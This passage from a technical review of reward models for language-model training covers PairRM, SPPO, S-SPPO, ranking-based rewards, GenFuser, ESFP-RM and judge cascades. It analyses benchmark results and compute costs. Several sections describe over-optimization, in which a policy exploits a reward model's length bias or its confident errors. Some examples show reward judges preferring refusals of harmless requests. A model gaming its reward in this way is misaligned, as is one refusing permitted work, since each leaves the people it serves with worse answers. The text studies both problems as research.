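When two answers are equally good, each has a 25% chance of winning, and the chance of a tie is 50%. This change let Chen, Yang and colleagues add tied pairs without the loss in quality.

### SPPO uses the size of the preference

DPO uses only PairRM's choice of winner, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference produce the same label. Wu and colleagues' self-play preference optimization (SPPO) uses the probability itself.

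PairRM's output s for a pair gives a win probability of σ(s). SPPO averages an answer's win probabilities against all five sampled answers, counting the comparison with itself as 0.5. If P is this average, the target for training is

log [π_new(y) / π_old(y)] = η(P − 1/2),

where π(y) is the probability that the language model writes the whole answer y, and η is 1,000. An answer that wins half its comparisons has a target of zero. Better answers should become more probable and worse ones less probable. The loss is the squared distance from the target.

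Suppose the best answer's win probabilities are 0.5 against itself and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 against the others. They average 0.7, so the answer's target change in log-probability is 1,000 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 200. If the answer has 400 tokens and the old model gives each a probability of 0.5, its log-probability is 400 × log 0.5, or −277. Reaching the target would raise this to −77, equivalent to a probability of 0.82 per token. If the worst answer has an average win probability of 0.35, its target is −150. For an answer of the same length and starting probability, that is equivalent to lowering each token's probability from 0.5 to 0.34.

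These are large changes, and one pass over the data with a small learning rate probably falls well short of them. But the targets still set the direction and strength of each update. At the start of a round, the new and old models are identical, so the left side of the equation is zero and the update for each answer is proportional to its target. An answer with an average of 0.52 has a target of 20, and its update is a tenth as strong as that of an answer with an average of 0.7.

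SPPO also gives the winner and the loser separate targets, while DPO trains only the gap between them. If the winner's log-probability falls by 1 and the loser's falls by 2, the gap widens by 1 and the DPO loss improves, even though the better answer is now less likely. SPPO would penalise the fall in the winner's probability.

The method comes from game theory. In each round, the language model competes against its previous version, and the goal is a model that no other model beats more than half the time. This goal makes sense even when preferences form cycles, which PairRM can represent. Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the models from all rounds approaches this goal, but the proof assumes that each round finds the best possible solution and that η shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Their experiments used a fixed η and three rounds, so the proof offers little assurance about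 the models they trained.

### SPPO's results

On AlpacaEval, three rounds of SPPO raised Mistral-7B's score from 17.11% to 28.53%. The same process raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 22.92% to 38.77%, above Llama 3 70B Instruct's 34.4%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, Mistral-7B's score rose from 12.6 to 23.3.

The gains were much smaller on questions with known answers. Llama's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, went from 65.59% to 65.60%. Training with PairRM therefore seems to have made the model more likely to give answers that judges prefer, with little effect on its knowledge.

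As Wu and colleagues emphasise, their SPPO training used no supervision from GPT-4 or another stronger model. But GPT-4 influenced the result indirectly, because PairRM had already learned from GPT-4's preferences in UltraFeedback. The training prompts also came from UltraFeedback, so PairRM judged answers to unusually familiar prompts.

### What repeated training does to the signal

Wu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B for three rounds with DPO and with IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the winning and losing answers. PairRM labelled the data in every case. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems.

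| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length (characters) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.11 | 1,676 | 41.93 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.81 | 1,723 | 40.33 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.23 | 2,028 | 39.95 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30 | 2,189 | 32.30 |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.78 | 1,693 | 43.75 |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.08 | 2,660 | 39.20 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06 | 2,760 | 37.45 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79 | 1,855 | 43.82 |
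| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89 | 2,019 | 44.35 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 2,163 | 42.68 |

With DPO, most of the benefit came in the first round, and the last round made the model worse. The drop of about 2 points on AlpacaEval could be chance, since the test has only 805 prompts, but the drop of almost 8 points in maths is harder to explain that way.

Over-optimization is the best-supported explanation. It happens when further training against a reward model keeps raising the reward while real quality falls. When Wu and colleagues used PairRM to compare all the trained models, it ranked each new round above the one before, including the rounds that did worse on AlpacaEval. It also ranked the final IPO model above the final SPPO model, although SPPO scored more than 8 points higher with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The maths results fit too, because PairRM did worse than chance on RewardBench's maths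 pairs and so gives poor guidance there. However, GPT-4 Turbo is also an imperfect judge, and Wu and colleagues ran no human evaluation.

"Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment" argues that SPPO avoided over-optimization, based partly on the fact that the final model's results still improved when PairRM picked from 16 answers. This shows that PairRM could still tell better answers from worse ones. But PairRM's picks improved Snorkel's DPO model by nearly the same amount, so the test doesn't show that SPPO avoids over-optimization better than DPO, the method it is meant to improve on.

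Wu and colleagues believe that IPO's results came from exploiting **a preference for length** in PairRM. They did not test this, for example by having PairRM compare short and padded versions of the same answer. The idea is plausible because PairRM was trained on UltraFeedback, which has a known length bias. But when PairRM picked from 16 answers, its picks were mostly shorter than average, which makes a strong preference for length less likely. The explanation could still fit this result if PairRM ranks very short answers last without ranking the longest first. DPO would then learn to avoid short answers, while best-of-16 would show no trend towards longer ones.

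Length also can't explain why SPPO did better than DPO, because their final answers were almost equally long. Another experiment suggests that length depends partly on how training uses PairRM's scores. Wu and colleagues kept SPPO's rule for choosing the winner and loser but estimated the win probabilities from those two answers instead of all five. After three rounds, answers averaged 1,961 characters instead of 2,163, and the length-controlled win rate was nearly the same, at 28.26%.

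Truncation is a possible but untested explanation. PairRM's nominal limit of 412 tokens per answer is about 1,800 characters, which is shorter than the average answer in DPO's last two rounds. If the software enforced that limit, PairRM scored many answers without their endings. The Hugging Face version allows longer answers when the prompt is short, so it would cut only unusually long ones. Wu and colleagues do not say which version they used. They could test this explanation by retraining with a model that accepts longer inputs, such as maywell's version.

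### S-SPPO and nearly identical answers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that PairRM often gives one answer a very high chance of winning even when the two answers mean almost the same thing. SPPO turns that high probability into a large target, so the language model learns to make one of these answers much more likely than the other.

S-SPPO, published in June 2026, still uses PairRM but weakens its verdict on similar answers. A separate encoder with only 23 million parameters turns each answer into a vector, and the similarity S between the two vectors is usually between 0 and 1. The corrected win probability is

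P′ = 1/2 + (1 − S)(P − 1/2).

If P is 0.7 and S is 0.9, P′ is 0.52 and the target falls from 200 to 20. If S is instead 0.2, P′ is 0.66 and the target falls only to 160. S-SPPO also adds a term to the loss that keeps the language model's own internal representations of the two answers apart.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after three rounds with Llama-3-8B. The judge is a newer GPT-4 Turbo setup than the one Wu and colleagues used.

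| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SPPO | 44.79 |
| + weaker targets for similar answers | 46.16 |
| + separate representations | 45.20 |
| + both (S-SPPO) | 47.46 |

Changing the judge made a bigger difference than changing the method. SPPO scored 38.77% with the old judge and 44.79% with the new one, a difference of 6 points without further training. With the old judge, S-SPPO scored 40.95%, about 2 points more than SPPO. A gain of that size could be chance in a single test, but S-SPPO also did better with Mistral-7B and with two other encoders for measuring similarity. On Arena-Hard, Llama's score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 over three rounds of SPPO and rose from 30.0 to 31.5 with S-SPPO. Answers still got longer with S-SPPO, and its final Llama model averaged 2,287 characters, compared with 2,066 for SPPO.

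The correction can discount PairRM's verdict even when two similarly worded answers differ in an important way. In the earlier medicine example, an encoder that measures overall similarity would probably score the "safe" and "unsafe" answers as almost identical, so S-SPPO would discard most of PairRM's verdict on them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for maths and code, where one sign can change the answer. They note that the correction can weaken an update but never reverse it. S-SPPO also scored slightly higher than SPPO on GSM8K.

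The improvement suggests that PairRM's confident verdicts on similar answers contained more noise than useful information, at least for general chat. But S-SPPO's correction makes nearly all targets smaller, and smaller updates alone might explain the gain. Chen, Zhu and colleagues could have tested this by shrinking every target by the same amount.

They defend using such an old, small reward model because comparing every pair with a judge of 100 billion parameters would take too much computation. With five answers per prompt, PairRM makes 20 comparisons if it reads each pair in both orders, or 400,000 for a round of 20,000 prompts. This argument is good against very large judges but weaker against medium-sized ones. At the speed measured for the 8-billion-parameter Rubric-RM-8B, 400,000 short judgements would take a little over three hours, and several GPUs could share the work. A full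 round of S-SPPO takes about 66 minutes on eight H100s, so a judge like this would slow training without making it impractical.

### Why a better judge can be a weak reward

Generative reward models have a different problem in reinforcement learning, where their advantage in choosing between answers may shrink. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama decoder and the same 40,500 human preferences. The generative model was much better at choosing between two answers, but using it as the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter language model gave barely better results than using the scalar model.

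The proposed cause is that the algorithm requires a number for each answer, while the judge is trained to choose between two. The usual solution is to compare each sampled answer with one reference answer and use the probability of the verdict token as the reward. But once the judge has written out its reasoning, the verdict is nearly settled, so the probability is close to 0 or 1.

Suppose four answers all beat the reference and get rewards of 0.999, 0.998, 0.999 and 0.997. These small differences are almost no evidence of which answer is best. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which turns differences in the third decimal place into full-sized training signals, with advantages of 0.90, −0.30, 0.90 and −1.51.

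Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) ignores the probabilities and counts wins. In one version, the judge compares the sampled answers with each other. If four answers win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, GRPO turns these counts into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. In the other version, the judge compares each sampled answer with a fixed set of answers called anchors, which come from a model that doesn't change during training. A given number of wins therefore means the same thing even as the language model improves.

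Both versions can also ask the judge to make each comparison several times and take the majority verdict. If the verdicts form a cycle, the first version searches for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes.

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval for a language model that reasons before it answers. These use a newer judge, GPT-5, so they aren't comparable with the results for SPPO. The number of judgements assumes eight sampled answers, eight anchors and one comparison per pair.

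| Reward | Judgements per prompt | 3-billion reward model | 8-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Scalar score | 8 | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdict probability, with reasoning | 8 | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Verdict probability, without reasoning | 8 | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Wins against the other answers | 28 | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Wins against anchors | 64 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
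| Wins against the other answers, 8 votes | 224 | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes | 512 | 37.5 | 41.3 |

Counting wins gave results 3 to 5 points better than using the verdict probability, even without voting. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also found gains on two other chat benchmarks and when they trained a Qwen model instead of Llama. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the best version with the 3-billion-parameter judge reached 48.4%, compared with 44.8% for the verdict probability.

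Some of this gain may come from using the judge more. Comparing eight answers with each other takes 28 judgements, while the usual method takes eight. Wang, Zhu and colleagues present anchors as a way to reduce the number of comparisons, but comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64. Anchors save work only with larger groups, such as 64 answers, where eight anchors require 512 comparisons instead of the 2,016 needed to compare all pairs.

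Two further tests would show how much the ranking itself matters. One would compare each answer with several references and average the verdict probabilities, so that the usual method also gets more judgements. The other would convert the scalar model's scores into ranks. If that helped as much, the advantage would come from evenly spaced rewards rather than from the generative judge. The two models' training data also differed, since the generative model learned from the human raters' written reasons, while the scalar model received only their choices.

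PairRM could supply the same kind of reward, since SPPO's average win probability is already a graded version of counting wins. In the earlier 1,000-token example, PairRM would need about 0.45 × 10¹⁴ operations to read all 28 pairs in both orders. A 3-billion-parameter judge that writes 500 tokens for each pair would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁴, even if it read each pair in only one order. Wang, Zhu and colleagues did not test an encoder, so it is unknown whether PairRM's less accurate rankings would be good enough.

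### Encoders as rewards for free-form answers

PrefBERT, the small encoder from *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, builds on ModernBERT and scores each answer against a reference answer. GRPO can use these scores directly, without pairwise comparisons between sampled answers. PrefBERT was trained on quality ratings of longer answers. People preferred answers from language models trained with it to answers from models trained with ROUGE-L or BERTScore, two automatic measures of similarity to a reference. PrefBERT is therefore a good replacement for those measures, but it still requires a reference answer for every training prompt.

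### When only the wording changes

Any reward model used in training must also be robust to changes in wording, because the language model generates many phrasings of the same answer and training reinforces those that score well. *reWordBench* (2025) tests this by altering benchmark questions and answers in ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them. Leading reward models, both scalar and generative, lost substantial accuracy, and some fell below chance.

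Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the loss on RewardBench's Chat Hard section. A language model trained with that reward model also gave better answers. The same method could be applied to PairRM, whose overconfidence on nearly identical answers looks like a related weakness.

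## Can a ranker and a text generator be combined?

PairRM can only choose among the answers a developer supplies. If every answer to a question about a medicine leaves out the same warning, the winner leaves it out too. LLM-Blender therefore has a second part, GenFuser, which writes a new answer from the ones PairRM ranks highest. Other designs use generated text to improve the judgement.

### Merging the top three answers

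GenFuser is a sequence-to-sequence model, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. Jiang and colleagues built it from Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters. It reads the prompt and the three answers that PairRanker ranks highest out of 11, then writes a new answer. During training, it learned to reproduce the reference answer for each prompt.

The table compares GenFuser's answers with PairRanker's picks on MixInstruct. ChatGPT was the judge for every row except the last, which measures similarity to the reference answer.

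| | PairRanker's pick | GenFuser's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| In the top three | 65.12% | 68.59% |
| At least as good as Vicuna's answer | 54.76% | 70.73% |
| At least as good as Open Assistant's answer | 57.79% | 77.72% |
| BERTScore | 72.97 | 79.09 |

The last row is the best evidence that a text generator can overcome a ranker's limit, which is that it can only choose among existing answers. An ideal ranker that used the reference answers to pick the closest of the 11 candidates every time would have reached a BERTScore of only 77.67. However, this ideal ranker beat GenFuser on two other similarity measures, BARTScore and BLEURT.

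The mean rank improved by only 0.19 places, while the share of answers at least as good as Open Assistant's rose by 20 percentage points. Ties may explain part of the difference, because they count as "at least as good" but not as wins in the ranking.

The larger problem, as with PairRanker, is that only ChatGPT judged which outputs were better. It may favour GenFuser's style because GenFuser learned to imitate reference answers that came mostly from OpenAI's models.

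The results also don't show that merging caused the improvement. A Flan-T5 model without GenFuser's training came last among the 11 models, with a mean rank of 8.81. GenFuser had both the training and the three answers, and Jiang and colleagues don't report a version with only the training. They also don't report results with three randomly chosen answers, which would show how much PairRanker's ranking contributes.

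Merging can also introduce errors. If one answer calls a medicine safe with alcohol and another calls it unsafe, GenFuser may keep the wrong claim, and no ranker checks the result. A developer could add a check by having PairRM compare the merged answer with the top-ranked original and keeping the winner.

### A decoder explains and an encoder judges

*Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ESFP-RM, a reward model in which a decoder from Meta's OPT family generates written reasons. A pointwise encoder, either BERT-large or DeBERTa-large, then uses those reasons as input when judging a response.

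For each answer, OPT writes two explanations of 50 to 80 words. One assumes that the answer is good and the other that it is bad. For the bare list of sickle-cell symptoms, the first might praise its completeness and the second might criticise its lack of detail. The encoder then reads the prompt, the answer, one explanation and a question about whether the answer is correct, with a blank for "Yes" or "No". It does this once with each explanation, and the reward is the higher of the two probabilities of "Yes":

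r = max[p("Yes" | favourable explanation), p("Yes" | critical explanation)].

If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, the reward is 0.8. The weakness of this rule is that a convincing defence of a bad answer raises its reward, and the criticism can't lower it. The fine-tuning method is meant to counter this by training the encoder to give the right verdict after reading either explanation.

The idea came from tests on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Adding explanations raised the two encoders' accuracy from 52% and 60% to 90% and 92%, and the two decoders' from 63% and 66% to 72% and 78%. However, the dataset's explanations can almost state the answer. For example, when the first sentence describes a woman with "a very big grin" and the second says she is happy, the explanation is "a grin suggests happiness". A reward model isn't given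 such an explanation for a new answer, so OPT has to generate arguments for both sides.

### ESFP-RM's results

Ning and colleagues used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on summaries of Reddit posts. They used GPT-4o to compare the results with those from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. The first three columns give the win rate excluding ties, so a figure below 50 means the method did worse than the ordinary one. The last column gives each reward model's average accuracy on unfamiliar preference data, taken from the two halves of RMB and from SHP, a Reddit dataset.

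| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Summaries | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, Llama 8B | 52.8 | 52.2 | 73.1 | 56.5 |
| Generative with explanation, Llama 8B | 53.3 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| Generative with explanation, Qwen 7B | 55.4 | 59.2 | 70.9 | 57.4 |
| DeBERTa without explanation | 41.3 | 46.3 | 64.2 | 54.5 |
| ESFP-RM with BERT | 55.1 | 58.5 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
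| ESFP-RM with DeBERTa | 61.1 | 61.2 | 70.4 | 61.1 |

The explanations clearly help the encoder. Without them, DeBERTa's accuracy on unfamiliar data falls by 6.6 points, and its win rate on helpfulness falls by almost 20. The decoders gain much less from explanations. But attributing this difference to the encoder would require a comparison with decoders that are given the same two explanations and also take the higher probability.

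Ning and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that ESFP-RM significantly outperforms generative reward models. The plain generative Llama model did best on summaries. ESFP-RM leads by 1.2 points on harmlessness, but only about 50 of the 100 comparisons in each round were not ties, so the lead amounts to less than one comparison per round. Its leads on helpfulness and unfamiliar data are larger.

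The generative models in this comparison were also weak. On unfamiliar data, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model built from Qwen averaged 58.7%, higher than any of them. Every model scored between 50% and 54% on SHP, close to chance. The comparison included no judge trained to reason at length, such as RM-R1. ESFP-RM's two RMB scores average 65.3%, while Chen, Li and colleagues reported 66.4% for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 and 73.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The two papers may have scored the benchmark differently.

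Whether ESFP-RM saves computation depends on the size of OPT. Ning and colleagues tested versions from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and found that larger ones soon stopped helping, but they do not state which size produced the main results. In the earlier example of a 200-token prompt and two 400-token answers, if each explanation has 100 tokens, judging the pair with a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT takes about 1.0 × 10¹³ operations. A 6.7-billion-parameter OPT takes 4.0 × 10¹³, more than the 2.4 × 10¹³ used by an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes 500 tokens.

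### Five reports for a scalar model

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Reward Model*, use five versions of Llama-3-8B, each of which writes a short report on an answer. The reports cover the answer's meaning, background facts about the people and things it mentions, its factual accuracy, its style, and its variety and creativity. A scalar reward model takes the prompt, the answer and all five reports as input and outputs a score. It learns from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

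A developer can read the reports to find out what went wrong, then retrain one of the models that write them without changing the others. Liu, Liang and colleagues designed the system for companies that run search and recommendation services, where a bad result might be irrelevant, out of date or from a poor source.

Adding the reports to InternLM2, a scalar model with 7 billion parameters, raised its average over three benchmarks from 52.0% to 63.1%. The 20-billion-parameter version rose from 56.4% to 64.3%. However, its score on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, fell from 61.7% to 59.8%. The largest gains came on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer. The smaller model rose from 19.9% to 46.8% on that part, which is still below chance.

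In the paper, Llama-3-8B also improved from 11.3% to 60.8%, but this gain is weak evidence about the reports. The starting model scored 2.6% on JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50%, so it probably failed to produce usable verdicts.

The accuracy report was the most useful, and removing it lowered scores by 12 to 15 points. It can still be wrong, as in the paper's illustration, where an answer with the claim that Apollo 11 brought back 382 kilograms of lunar soil passes the fact check, even though the fact check for the other answer lists the weight as 21.55 kilograms.

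The five writers can run at the same time, which reduces the waiting time but not the amount of computation. If each report has 100 tokens, writing the reports for the pair in the example takes about 11 × 10¹³ operations, more than four times as many as the 8-billion-parameter judge uses.

### Writing only when the first verdict is uncertain

ESFP-RM and the Structural Reward Model write about every answer, however easy the judgement. CAMEL, from Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, writes only when it is uncertain. It is a 14-billion-parameter decoder built from Qwen3. It reads both answers and first gives a verdict token, "A" or "B". Its confidence is the gap between the log-probabilities of the two tokens:

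c = |log p("A") − log p("B")|.

If c is at least 5, meaning that one token is at least about 148 times as probable as the other, the first verdict stands. Otherwise, CAMEL writes a reflection that compares the answers again, then gives a final verdict. In the earlier example, where "A" had a probability of 0.54 and "B" 0.36, c is 0.41, so CAMEL would write a reflection.

A model could learn to repeat its first verdict whatever the reflection contains. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues included each training pair twice, once with "A" forced as the first verdict and once with "B". One of the two is always wrong, and only the final verdict is rewarded, so the model has to learn to correct a wrong first verdict.

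The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two rows show a model that trained without forced first verdicts.

| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL, never reflects | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| CAMEL, reflects when uncertain | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| CAMEL, always reflects | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |
| No forced verdicts, never reflects | 91.2 | 83.5 | 62.9 | 79.2 |
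| No forced verdicts, always reflects | 90.0 | 84.0 | 74.2 | 82.7 |

The paper's headline figure of 82.9% comes from the version that always reflects. Reflecting only when uncertain keeps about 70% of the gain. The forced verdicts add only 0.2 points when the model always reflects, although Zhu and colleagues call them crucial.

The reflections can correct simple misreadings. In one example, a user asks how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. CAMEL first ranks a refusal above crafting instructions, with a confidence of only 0.13. It then writes that the question concerns a game and reverses the ranking.

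### The cost of a cascade

CAMEL uses one model for both steps, while a cascade sends uncertain pairs to a second, larger judge. PairRM could be the first model in a cascade. Its output is also a difference between two scores, so the size of that output could serve as the measure of confidence.

Let one judgement by PairRM cost 1 unit. In the earlier example, an 8-billion judge that writes 500 tokens costs 30. If PairRM settles 70% of pairs and the judge takes the rest, the mean cost is

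1 + 0.3 × 30 = 10 units,

compared with 30 for sending every pair to the judge. The 1 applies to all pairs, because PairRM has to read a pair before anyone knows whether it is hard. On cost alone, the cascade is worthwhile as soon as PairRM settles more than 1 pair in 30.

The saving is smaller on difficult pairs. CAMEL settled 67% of RewardBench pairs with its first verdict but only 34% of JudgeBench pairs. At 34%, the cascade uses about 21 units. Difficult pairs may also need longer judgements. On RewardBench, CAMEL's reflections averaged about 1,000 tokens when it reflected on only the least certain tenth of pairs, and about 750 when it reflected on three-quarters of them.

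### When the small model is confidently wrong

The calculation gives the cascade's cost but not its accuracy, which depends on how often the small model is wrong about the pairs it decides, because the judge never reads those pairs. CAMEL's results show how much this error rate can vary. The table includes only errors in first verdicts.

| Benchmark | Settled at once | Errors among these | Errors among the rest | Confident errors that reflection would fix |
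|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% | 10 of 61 |
| RM-Bench | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% | 385 of 877 |
| JudgeBench | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% | 8 of 48 |

Confidence is useful on all three benchmarks, since uncertain verdicts are wrong far more often than confident ones. But it is poorly calibrated, meaning that the model's stated probabilities don't match how often it is right. A confidence of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, or fewer than 1 error in 100, but the actual rate was 3 in 100 on RewardBench and 23 in 100 on JudgeBench. A developer who chose the confidence threshold on RewardBench would badly underestimate the errors on harder questions.

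Suppose the small model in a cascade decides 70% of pairs with these error rates, and the judge is right on 80% of the rest. The cost is 10 units in every row.

| Errors among settled pairs | Accuracy of the cascade | Accuracy with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 91.9% | 97.9% |
| 12.5% | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| 22.9% | 78.0% | 84.0% |

In the last row, even a perfect judge can't raise accuracy above 84%. To exceed that, a developer would have to improve the small model or raise the threshold, which costs more because it sends more pairs to the judge.

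Forcing CAMEL to reflect corrects some of its confident errors but not others. When someone asks how best to destroy an old building on their own property, CAMEL confidently ranks a refusal above sensible advice about permits and professional demolition, and reflection doesn't change the verdict. In a chemistry problem, two solutions agree until the last step, which takes a fourth root. CAMEL confidently chooses the wrong one, but when forced to reflect, it redoes the arithmetic and corrects the choice. A cascade saves money by skipping reflection when the first verdict is confident, so it would miss this correction.

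CAMEL's threshold won't transfer to PairRM. In LLM-Blender's example, PairRM's score favours "hi!" over an obscene dismissal by only 1.90, so a threshold of 5 would send even that pair to the judge. A developer would need to measure PairRM's error rate at each level of confidence, using a sample of labelled pairs from the intended use. Dividing PairRM's scores by a constant, as Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did with their encoder, can make the probabilities more accurate on average. But it doesn't change which pairs have the highest confidence, so it can't help identify the errors among them.

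PairRM in particular may cause trouble in a cascade. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that it often gives one of two nearly identical answers a very high chance of winning, although a cascade should send such pairs to the judge. One safeguard is to run PairRM on each pair in both orders and also send the judge any pair whose winner changes. The second run adds only 1 unit, for a total of 11 if the judge still receives 30% of pairs.

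Confident mistakes by the small model are more dangerous in reinforcement learning, because over-optimization makes the answers that exploit them more common and the judge never receives those answers. A developer can check for this by also sending the judge a random 5% of the pairs the small model has settled. If the two models disagree on these pairs increasingly often, that would show that the threshold no longer works. In the 70% example, the check adds about 1 unit to the mean cost.
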